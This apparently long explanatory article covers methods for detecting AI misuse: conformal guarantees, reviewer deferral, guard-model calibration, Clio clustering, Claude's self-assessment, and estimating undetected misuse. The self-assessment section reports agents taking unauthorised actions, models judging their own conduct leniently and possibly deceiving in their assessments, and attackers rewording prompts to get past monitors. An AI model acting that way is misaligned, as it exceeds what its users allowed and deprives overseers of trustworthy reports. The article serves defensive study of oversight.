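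### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single label with a set of labels that probably includes the right one. In monitoring, the set might contain "permitted", "misuse" or both, and a set with both amounts to an abstention.

In the most common version, the provider sets aside n labelled examples that it did not train on and measures how unusual each one looks for its label. For a new request and a candidate label, it then calculates

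conformal p-value = (1 + number of set-aside examples at least as unusual as the request) / (n + 1).

Conformal prediction builds a set of possible labels for each input, keeping only those whose p-value is above a chosen error level, α. The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but more of the sets then contain both labels.

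However, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the guarantee as marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the set-aside data and the new case together. In the worked example, a system that always returned "permitted" would be right 99.99% of the time, so it would satisfy a 95% guarantee while missing all misuse.

Calibrating each label on its own examples fixes this, because the set would then omit the label "misuse" for no more than a fraction α of misuse on average. Separate calibration can also produce an empty set, which suggests that the request resembles neither kind of example and is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous. But the guarantee for misuse is an average over all misuse, so it could hold even if the system missed every request about a rare weapon. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions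 about the data, the only way to get a guarantee for each individual request is to return every label every time.

The guarantee also doesn't make accusations reliable. With α at 1%, up to 1% of permitted conversations could lose the label "permitted". In the example, that is about 100,000 conversations a day, compared with 1,000 that really are misuse, so almost all the sets containing only "misuse" could be wrong while the guarantee still holds. Small samples are a separate problem, because the conformal p-value can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of known examples. A provider with fewer than 99 known examples of misuse could never drop the label "misuse" at the 1% level, and would have to abstain on or block every conversation.

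A guarantee that holds on average over possible sets of calibration data may also fail for the particular set a provider drew. A related method, risk control, limits the chance of this. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies risk control to a general-purpose language model used as a safety classifier. The developer may have no score to set a threshold on and can then change only the written instructions. The method searches for instructions that let through as many harmless queries as possible while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a limit, with high probability over the calibration data.

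All these guarantees assume at least exchangeability, which means that the new request could just as well have been one of the set-aside examples. New methods of attack break this assumption, and Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use the break as a warning sign. Their detector compares a stream of attack prompts with each known jailbreak method and raises an alarm only when none of them explains the recent prompts. A version that looks only at the latest prompts detected 46% of unseen sources, and one that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. When either version was added to an existing jailbreak detector, the share of originally successful attacks that were escalated rose by 7 to 10 percentage points.

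### When reviewers make mistakes too

The cost calculation assumed perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that they clear 10% of the misuse they see and block 5% of the permitted use. A review then costs

R + p × 0.10 × M + (1 − p) × 0.05 × B.

With the same losses as before, the lower end of the band hardly moves, from 0.002 to 0.0028, but the upper end falls from 0.8 to 0.068. Above 0.068 the provider does better to block without review, because a wrongful block loses at most 10, while a reviewer who clears one misuser in ten exposes the provider to a harm of 1,000. For the database-wiping request from the offboarding conversation, with p at 0.3, the expected loss is 2 with a perfect review, 7 with a block and about 32 with a review by these fallible reviewers. The upper end of the band therefore depends heavily on how good the reviewers are, and a reviewer who sees only the messages the classifier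 saw may add little.

In learning to defer, the rule for handing a case to a human reviewer accounts for the reviewer's mistakes. The name comes from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2018). *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such systems, gives the general formula, which adds the loss from the machine's errors on the cases it keeps to the loss from the human's errors on the cases it defers. The system should therefore compare the two on each case instead of relying only on its own confidence. It might keep a request it is only 70% sure about if reviewers do worse on requests of that kind, and defer one it is 90% sure about if reviewers almost never get those wrong.

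*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train such a system from samples of the expert's decisions, without a model of how the expert thinks. The method learns a classifier and a second function that assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. It treats the problem as classification in which some errors count more than others.

The training also requires correct labels, so that the system can learn where reviewers make mistakes. Often a provider can judge what counts as misuse only by its reviewers' own decisions. If it treats those decisions as correct, the reviewers' measured error rate is zero, and the system will defer to them too often. Deferral also affects later training. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models content moderation in which the AI trains on human labels for the posts that people review,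 so the choice of which posts to defer determines what the AI can learn from.

### How far to trust the scores

The cost thresholds apply to the true probability of misuse, and a classifier supplies only a score. The score is calibrated if 30% of the requests that score 0.3 really are misuse, and likewise at every other value. To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute

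expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, for nine openly available safety classifiers on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average error for any classifier was 14.4 percentage points on users' prompts and 11.4 on models' replies. Several of the classifiers made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Under jailbreak attacks, a classifier called WildGuard scored 92.8% on a combined measure of precision and recall, but its calibration error on prompts was 34.9 points.

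Errors of that size would make a threshold of 0.002 almost meaningless if they extended to the bottom of the scale, and the average does not show whether they do. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions hidden in the text an AI system reads, similarly finds that a pooled calibration error can conceal confident misses. A provider should therefore check calibration near the thresholds it uses. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

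The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the classifier's odds by a constant fitted to labelled data. Hu reported that it greatly reduced calibration error in small general-purpose models. The best constants in that test ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so a stated confidence of 99% should have been about 85% with the smallest constant and 62% with the largest.

Scaling on a benchmark does not adjust for how rare misuse is in live traffic. Half the items in Hu's test were harmful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the correction for a change in prevalence, which shifts every score's log-odds by the same amount, or equivalently multiplies the odds:

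new odds = old odds × (odds of misuse in live traffic / odds of misuse in the test).

A score of 0.99 from a balanced test means the odds of misuse are 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 live requests is misuse, those odds fall to about 1 to 100. The probability of misuse, p, is then about 0.0098, which is in the example's range for review. A score of 0.95 gives a p of about 0.0019, so the provider should allow the request. This correction assumes that misuse and permitted use each look the same in live traffic as they did in the test.

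Calibration matters less if the provider only wants to send its most doubtful cases to reviewers, because the classifier then only needs to rank cases correctly by how likely it is to be wrong. Hu tested this by handing over the half of the test items on which each model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, so good calibration did not ensure that its least confident answers were the ones most likely to be wrong. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. No provider could review half its traffic, and the gains from reviewing 1% would probably be much smaller.

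Other signals can improve the order. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let language models answer a moderation question with "yes", "no", "inconclusive" for lack of evidence, or "inconclusive" because the policy is unclear. The two inconclusive answers roughly match ambiguous and contested usage. The researchers propose sending cases that lack evidence to senior reviewers and using cases where the policy is unclear to revise it. They then trained a small model to predict when the moderating model was wrong, based on its answers, token probabilities and stated confidence.

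Compared with the best simple confidence threshold, this reduced escalations from 331 to 148 and the total cost from $132 to $38 when GPT-4o mini moderated a set of English texts. The simple threshold was worse than never abstaining, which would have cost $127. On a set of videos the gains were less consistent, and for two of the nine models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, trusting every answer was still the cheapest policy. Asking models to reason step by step made them more confident without improving calibration. These savings do not carry over to the misuse example, where a review costs 0.2% of a miss, because in the study a review was priced at about 64% of an error, based on lost customers.

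### When the traffic changes

A threshold that suits current traffic may fail when the traffic changes. Priye and colleagues tested this with a classifier that sorts users' requests by intent and had a target precision of 90%. When requests outside its categories rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data with the exact new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the classifier then decided only 45.5% of requests.

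A change in what the same inputs meant was harder to repair. At a 5% shift, fresh labels restored precision only by roughly halving coverage, and at 10% the recalibrated system abstained on everything. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

Abstention can fail unnoticed if a classifier makes its new errors with high confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers on increasingly altered images. Declining the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy on normal images, but the benefit fell to zero as the alterations became more severe, and it turned negative for the most overconfident models. The models' confidence did not reveal the change.

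The problem is worse for misuse, because misusers can learn what the provider allows and change their requests to match. A value of p that was correct when the provider set its threshold may become wrong as misusers adapt to that threshold.

### How large the unclassified share should be

A provider that chooses the action with the lowest expected cost can confidently label a request when p, the probability of misuse, lies outside the review band. The share of traffic it leaves unclassified therefore depends partly on its own choices. In the worked example, 800 of the 100,790 flagged conversations are misuse, so if the flag is the only evidence, p is 0.0079 for each. Allowing them all costs 800,000 a day, blocking them all costs about 1 million, and reviewing them all costs about 200,000 if review is perfect and costs 2 per conversation. So the provider should review them all, which leaves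 about 1% of its traffic unclassified. If a review costs 8, reviewing them all costs about 806,000, slightly more than allowing them, and the same conversations count as permitted even though their scores have not changed.

Limited capacity has the same effect as a higher price per review. A hundred reviewers who take five minutes per conversation can read about 9,600 a day, less than a tenth of those flagged. If the classifier's scores distinguish among the flagged conversations, the provider should start with those where a review saves the most. In this example, those have p near 0.0099, where a review saves 7.9. At p = 0.5 a review saves only 3, because the expected loss from blocking is only 5. Requests near p = 0.5 would come first if wrongly blocking a request and wrongly allowing one were equally harmful.

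A provider can also make reviews cheaper by having a larger model do them, in a kind of cascade that Kramár and colleagues trace to a 2001 object detector. At a review cost of 0.01, the lower end of the band falls to 1 in 100,000, so the larger model could usefully check far more traffic than people can. The larger model's mistakes limit how far the upper end can rise, just as a human reviewer's do.

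For the gravest harms, this calculation can require more review than anyone could supply. A provider might raise M to 1,000,000 for help with a biological weapon. If all the misuse in the example were of that kind, allowing even an unflagged conversation, with its 1 in 49,500 chance of misuse, would carry an expected loss of about 20, compared with 10 for blocking it and 2 for reviewing it. The provider would have to review all 10 million conversations a day or block them. To avoid that choice, it has to separate the few topics where such harm is possible from everything else and apply the stricter thresholds only there.

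## Finding unfamiliar misuse in unclassified traffic

The cost thresholds cannot be applied to a harm that nobody has thought of, because nobody has labelled the examples needed to estimate p. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a typical case, the October 2024 launch of a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. Anthropic had tested it for the risks it could foresee, but recognised that it could not foresee them all. To find the rest, a provider has to search its traffic without first defining what it is looking for.

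### Recognising that a request is new

An ordinary classifier is badly suited to this search, because it can only choose among the categories it learned. Scheirer and colleagues set out the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). A linear classifier, for example, divides all possible inputs with one flat boundary, and everything on one side gets the same label, however far it lies from any training example. They call the regions far from known examples open space, and define

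open-space risk = open space the classifier assigns to a known category / all the space it assigns to that category.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary error on known examples. Their classifier adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that a label covers a slab instead of half the space, and anything outside the slab counts as unknown. The slab still extends infinitely in the other directions, so the method reduces open-space risk without removing it.

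Out-of-distribution detection, a closely related task, tests whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. One common method treats low confidence as a sign of novelty, so it misses novel inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. Another measures how far a request's activations lie from those of the training examples.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) examines when any such method can be relied on. It uses a standard from learning theory, which requires the detector's error to approach the lowest that any detector in its family could reach as the number of training examples grows, whatever unfamiliar data turns up. The paper proves that this is generally impossible when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. In the offboarding conversation, for example, suppose every database-wiping request in the training data came from an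 administrator, and intruders then start to send the same messages. The best way to treat the next message depends on how many intruders there now are, which can't be learned from training data collected before they arrived.

Even without overlap, learning remains impossible if the unfamiliar data could be anything at all, the possible inputs are unlimited and the family of detectors has limited complexity. Fang and colleagues found narrower conditions under which learning is possible, for instance when there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of detectors is rich enough. The number of possible conversations of limited length is finite, but far too large for this result to help. Any novelty detector that a provider runs therefore relies on an assumption about what new misuse will look like.

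### Why unusual is not the same as malicious

Even a perfect novelty detector would flag mostly harmless conversations. Sommer and Paxson made this argument about computer networks in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Researchers had spent years building systems that learn a network's normal traffic and raise an alert at anything else, yet very few operators used them. Sommer and Paxson explain this partly by noting that machine learning is good at finding things similar to past examples. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic. It treats everything else as suspect, which makes sense only if its training data covers everything normal.

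Network traffic is too varied for that, and AI usage is surely more varied still. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's summary of its research for general readers, lists dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry" among the things people used Claude for, and some harmless use will always be new. Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that errors are more serious in security than in most uses of machine learning. Recommending the wrong book does a shop little harm, but an analyst has to investigate every false alarm.

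If 1,000 of 10 million daily conversations were misuse and a detector flagged the strangest 1%, 99 of every 100 alerts would be false even if the detector caught every case of misuse.

A lot of misuse looks ordinary, so it is too optimistic to assume that misuse will look unusual. A fraudster who asks for a polite email to a pensioner writes much like an office worker, so no measure of how unusual a request is would flag it.

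Sommer and Paxson called the deeper difficulty a semantic gap. The detector flags activity that differs from the norm, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. This gap can be wide even when a system looks for a particular harm. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the affected messages with instructions to flag harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to test it. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual use. Most of the alerts had an innocent explanation once staff knew who had sent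 the messages, but a provider would often not know this about its ordinary customers.

Sommer and Paxson advised operators to narrow anomaly detection to a particular kind of activity rather than abandon it, and to work out in advance what an alert would mean. Anthropic does something similar when it searches for unfamiliar misuse, and it also groups conversations so that an analyst can judge hundreds of them together.

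### How Clio groups conversations

Clio is the system that Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2024. It sorts a large sample of conversations by subject, without anyone deciding beforehand what the subjects are. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts facets from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. Software computes simpler facets directly, such as the number of turns.
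2. Another model converts one of the written facets into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. A language model reads sample conversations from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a summary.
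4. The system arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings, and analysts explore them on a map that they can colour by size, growth or classifier scores.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats about known topics. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That result is reassuring for common topics, but the test did not measure whether Clio can find a handful of harmful conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At the same rate, covering all 10 million daily conversations in the worked example would cost about $4,900 a day.

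Clio also has four layers of privacy protection. The model omits private details when it summarises a conversation and again when it describes a cluster. The system discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining cluster whose summary contains private information. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters.

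The minimum cluster size could hide a lone misuser, whose cluster might contain only one account. Anthropic therefore drops the size rule and the final check when it runs Clio to look for misuse, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this as a different version of the system. Both versions exclude some customers with zero data retention.

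In one safety run, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The usage was scattered, and no single conversation broke the usage policy. But investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, which the policy forbids, and Anthropic removed them. Other clusters led investigators to accounts that used an identical elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to people reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed several of these groups, but Clio found them because it compares meanings.

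For the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on only those. For the computer-use launch, it did the same with conversations in which Claude was operating a computer. This is close to Sommer and Paxson's advice, since a cluster that would be lost among all of Claude's traffic stands out in a narrower sample. The election searches found mostly legitimate use. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's policy at the time already prohibited this, so the search located a known kind of misuse.

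### Where Clio and the classifiers disagreed

A provider can also use clusters to check its existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. If a cluster has a high average score but few flags, the classifiers may be missing misuse. A low-scoring cluster with many flags probably contains false alarms.

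The second group included job seekers asking for help with their résumés, apparently because the classifiers treated the personal details in them as an attempt to track somebody. It also included security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. In the first group, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules, so these percentages do not measure recall. A missed flag also did not always mean a harmful answer, since the model might have refused.

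Across clusters, the correlation between the two measures was 0.71. The square of that is about 0.5, so differences in flag rates account for roughly half of the variation in concern scores. Agreement on individual conversations may well be lower, because averaging over clusters tends to smooth out disagreements.

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth for this comparison. That is reasonable for finding leads, which staff then investigate, and Anthropic did not take automated action against accounts based on clusters alone. But if the scoring model and the classifiers both miss a new harm, its cluster scores low on both measures and the comparison shows no discrepancy. Estimating what every detector missed requires other methods, such as reading a random sample.

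The paper acknowledges that Clio is also weak at finding rare misuse. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and k-means puts every conversation in some cluster, even one that resembles no other. Five requests for help with a new kind of poisoning might land in a cluster of 200 conversations about household chemicals. If those five score 5 for concern and the rest score 1, the cluster's average is 1.1. The paper's chart of disagreements leaves out clusters with an average below 1.75, and this cluster would reach that only if nearly one in five conversations scored 5. An analyst could sort clusters by their highest score instead of their average, but would then have to read individual alerts again, many of them false.

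### Asking the model that had the conversation

Anthropic's more recent method scores each conversation separately, so it doesn't need misuse to form a cluster. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run since June 2026. After Claude replies to a user, the system appends a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it was, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused. It also explains in one sentence what led to the assessment.

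The user never sees this exchange, and it does not carry over into the rest of the conversation, according to 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. In the report's example, a user who claims to be running a company's security exercise asks for a script that encrypts a folder, then asks for it to delete the originals, leave a ransom note and spread to other machines. Claude writes the script. In the hidden assessment that follows, Claude labels the conversation as ransomware, gives it the top priority score of 10 and records that it did not refuse.

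The method adds less than 2% to the computing power needed to run the model. The model has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so it only has to read the instruction and write about ten tokens. AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), another Chinese report, says that some separate safety models take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

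A larger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was given Anthropic's internal policies in its prompt and wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. The training set paired real violations with innocent requests that look similar, such as a scan of a hospital's internal servers and a student's exam question about how software flaws work. It also contained many conversations in which Claude had complied with a harmful request. The researchers trained Claude only on the assessment at the end of each conversation, so that it would not learn to comply with such requests. A second stage rewarded Claude for correct labels and for priority scores close to those from Mythos Preview.

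On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Self-assessment improves sharply with model size. In a comparison of four sizes at the same false-positive rate, the smallest model caught about 16%, the middle two 44% and 53%, and the largest 96%. If that pattern holds, the method will improve with each new model without much extra work.

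Even at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment produces more flags than Anthropic's staff can read, so each night the company groups the flags by organisation and refers organisations with several serious flags to its enforcement team. AI寒武纪 reports that self-assessment detected more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026 it led the company to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate scams that lure victims into false relationships and take their money. 新智元 reports that more than half of the violating organisations found through self-assessment had set off no other alarm in the previous month.

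Child abuse and fraud are already defined harms, though, and only their detection was new in these cases. The better evidence about unfamiliar harms is that roughly a third of the flags fell outside Anthropic's existing list of rules. The less typical activity that AI寒武纪 lists includes attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train another model, and agents that took actions their users had not authorised. A flag with no matching rule is only a suggestion, and the company may decide the activity is fine.

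The researchers also directly tested whether the method finds novel misuse by removing all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is better than Fang and colleagues' theorems might suggest, but it does not contradict them. Claude had been given no assessments of fraud, but its general training presumably included a great deal of writing about fraud and the harm it does. In effect, the method relies on the assumption any novelty detector needs, that new misuse will be harmful in ways people have already written about. The test cannot show how well the method would work on harms for which that assumption is false.

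### How far to trust a self-assessment

The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier. Both Chinese reports go further and present it as the share of potential violations that the system catches. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of actual misuse, and self-assessment finds 78% of that. Self-assessment could then catch anywhere from 62% of actual misuse, if it finds none of what the stronger classifier missed, to 82%, if it finds all of it. The lower end is more likely because Claude learned to agree with a teacher model and, as AI寒武纪 notes, inherits the teacher's blind spots. If the stronger classifier resembles the teacher, some of the agreement comes from that resemblance.

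The 1% has a similar problem, which matters more here. A conversation that self-assessment flags and the stronger classifier does not counts as a false positive, even if it really is misuse. Any unfamiliar harm that only self-assessment recognised would appear in the results as an error. People would have to read a sample of the conversations that only self-assessment flagged to estimate how many contain such harm.

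*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) raises a different objection. If a user has talked Claude into writing ransomware, the same model may accept the same excuse when it assesses the same conversation. A separate moderation model may understand less, but the trick that persuaded Claude has not already worked on it.

There is some evidence against this. In the ransomware example, Claude complied and then gave the conversation the highest priority, as its training on such conversations intended. In a test with 24 harmful tasks, self-assessment flagged 21 of the attempts, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. Blocking requests as soon as Claude flagged them cut the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which message was blocked and reword it. Anthropic therefore uses the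 assessments after the fact. Now that it has published the method, attackers can also write prompts aimed at the hidden assessment, and the test may be a poor guide to how well the method would work against those prompts.

A second safeguard is useful to the extent that it catches misuse the first one misses, so the objection is also wrong to treat independence as all or nothing. Two safeguards that each miss 20% of misuse will together miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same cases. Self-assessment probably shares many failures with Claude's own refusals, since a disguise that works on the model while it answers may also work afterwards. It seems to share fewer with Anthropic's other detectors, because many of the organisations it found had set off no other alarm. This supports adding self-assessment to the other classifiers, not replacing them with it.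 O'Shei reaches much the same practical conclusion and recommends pairing self-checks with fixed controls that a model cannot bypass through argument.

The objection is strongest when the model itself has done something wrong. A user's misuse gives Claude no obvious reason to hide anything, but an agent that exceeded its instructions would be reporting on its own conduct. Self-assessment has caught several such agents. However, according to 新智元, Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that a model tends to judge its own actions more leniently, and a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments.

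## Estimating how much misuse the unclassified share contains

Every detector described so far misses an unknown amount of misuse. A provider needs to estimate that amount to decide how strictly to treat its unclassified share, but the figures it already has are poorly suited to this. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That number would rise if misuse rose, but also if Anthropic hired more investigators or improved a classifier. It may also include bans unrelated to misuse, since the company enforces its terms of service and its list of supported regions as well as its usage policy.

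Published case studies are even less representative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and a network of fake dating apps. The company says it chose these cases because they were notable and novel, not typical.

### Labels exist only where someone looked

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail. Judges can later learn whether a defendant they released committed another crime, but not whether a defendant they jailed would have. Court records therefore contain outcomes only for released defendants, and judges may have based their decisions on things the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in court.

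When an AI provider blocks a request, it doesn't learn what the user would have done with the answer. If it allows a request and nobody reviews it, the provider usually doesn't find out either. Suppose staff review 1,000 flagged conversations and find 50 cases of misuse. That 5% rate applies to conversations that resemble what the classifier was built to flag, and it is almost no help in estimating how much misuse the rest contain.

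Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid part of the problem with a method they call contraction. Some judges release far more defendants than others, and courts often assign cases more or less at random. The most lenient judge's records therefore contain outcomes for many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. Researchers can check which of these defendants an algorithm would have jailed and how many crimes that would have prevented. A provider could create similar variation by reviewing a random selection of accounts at a lower threshold than usual. This would give it labels for some cases it normally skips, but none for cases that score below the lower threshold.

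Lenders have had the same gap in their data for decades, because they see repayments only from the applicants they accepted. Methods for estimating the missing outcomes are called reject inference. One common method takes the default rate of accepted applicants with similar scores and multiplies it by some factor, because rejected applicants are probably worse risks. A provider that found 0.1% misuse in its labelled traffic could likewise assume twice that rate, 0.2%, in the unclassified share, but the factor of two would be a guess. *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) concludes that reject inference cannot work reliably without extra assumptions or new information. A lender can get new information by granting loans to a few applicants it would normally reject and accepting the losses.

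Card companies eventually get most of their missing labels. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system in which investigators check a small number of alerts each day and report back quickly, while all other transactions are labeled only after customers have had time to dispute them. The quick labels come only from transactions that an algorithm already found suspicious, so the two groups differ. On more than 75 million transactions, training separate classifiers on the quick and delayed labels and then combining them worked better than training one classifier on all the labels.

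Card companies can correct for delays in fraud reports because they can count on customers to notice strange charges. If a third of cases usually surface within a month, 120 cases confirmed in that time suggest about 360 in total. An AI provider can't rely on the same correction, because it will never learn whether much of its unclassified usage was misuse. For example, a business whose ledger was wiped by an intruder doesn't know which model helped, if any did, so it can't report the misuse to the provider.

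### The range without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach to missing data that begins by assuming nothing about the missing cases. Take a provider with 20 million conversations, of which its systems have labelled 18 million and left 2 million unclassified, and let u be the unknown fraction of misuse among the 2 million. Then

total misuse = labelled share × misuse rate in labelled traffic + unclassified share × u.

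If a provider cannot classify 10% of its traffic, and 0.1% of the other 90% is misuse, then misuse in the classified traffic makes up 0.09% of all traffic. Misuse in the unclassified traffic adds between 0%, if none of it is misuse, and 10%, if all of it is, so total misuse lies between 0.09% and 10.09%. This range is nearly useless, and measuring the classified traffic more precisely would not narrow it, because the width of the range always equals the unclassified share. The range also assumes that the existing labels are correct, and confident errors in them would shift both ends.

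This method is useful because it shows how much each further assumption narrows the range. The lower bound rises to 0.10% if a provider assumes that unclassified conversations are at least as likely to be misuse as labelled ones, and the upper bound falls to 0.59% if it assumes that no more than 1 in 20 unclassified conversations is misuse. Nearly all the narrowing comes from the second assumption, which is also the one that needs evidence.

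### Reading a random sample

The most direct evidence comes from choosing unclassified conversations by chance and having people read them. If they read n conversations and find no misuse, the highest rate that fits the result with 95% confidence is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

If staff read 3,000 unclassified conversations and find no misuse, the upper limit on the misuse rate in the unclassified share is about 0.1%. At five minutes per conversation, this takes 250 hours and lowers the upper bound on total misuse from 10.09% to 0.10%. But 0.1% of 2 million conversations is still 2,000, which is far too many for the gravest harms. To lower the limit to 20 conversations, staff would have to read 300,000 without finding any misuse, which would take 25,000 hours.

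When the sample does contain misuse, an estimate based on only a few cases is imprecise. Six cases in a sample of 3,000 give an estimate of 0.2%, or 4,000 conversations in the whole unclassified share, with a 95% interval from roughly 1,500 to 8,700.

These calculations assume that a reader can recognize misuse, which is doubtful for many conversations in the unclassified share by definition. Researchers who measure misinformation have the same problem. The annotators in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) could mark a post as borderline, unverifiable or "don't know". Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 sampled conversations are still ambiguous after human review and the other 2,700 are clean. The rate in the unclassified share could then be anywhere from about 0 to 10%, so Manski's bounds apply again on a smaller scale.

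Sampling does make those 300 cases practical to investigate, though. A provider cannot investigate 200,000 ambiguous conversations, but for 300 it can review each account's history, ask the customer for proof of authorisation, or wait a few months to see whether the target reports an attack. Some cases will remain unresolved, and the provider should report them as a range instead of dropping them.

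The unit of sampling matters too. A random conversation will rarely reveal scattered usage, so for that the provider has to draw whole accounts and read everything in them. It cannot sample at all from customers whose conversations it does not keep. The result also describes only the period sampled, because misusers adapt. (Random review may deter some of them as well, but an estimate needs only the random choice.)

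### Sampling more where misuse is likelier

A provider usually has some idea where the misuse is, and stratified sampling uses it without letting it bias the result. The provider divides the traffic into groups, or strata, samples each separately, and adds them up in proportion to their size:

estimate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of traffic × misuse rate found in its sample).

Suppose that classifiers give a high score to 40,000 of the 2 million unclassified conversations, and that 5% of these are misuse, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the other 1.96 million. The true total would be about 2,200 cases of misuse. A simple random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three cases, and the resulting estimate of the total would have a standard error of about 1,200. If reviewers instead read 1,500 randomly chosen conversations from the high-scoring group and 1,500 from the rest,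 they would find about 75 cases, and the standard error would fall to about 550.

More than four-fifths of the remaining variance comes from the low-scoring stratum. The 1,500 conversations read there will probably contain no misuse. The provider could then rule out only a rate above 0.2%, or 3,900 conversations, which is more than the true total for both strata. Misuse that no classifier recognises falls in this stratum, so stratification helps least with the least familiar kinds of misuse.

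Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has run a more refined version daily for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works. Each image's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the site's enforcement models. Images without a score get a typical one, and a small constant added to every score keeps low-risk images from dropping out of the draw. If p is the probability of drawing an image, the estimate is

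prevalence = (sum of views/p over violating images in the sample) / (sum of views/p over all images in the sample).

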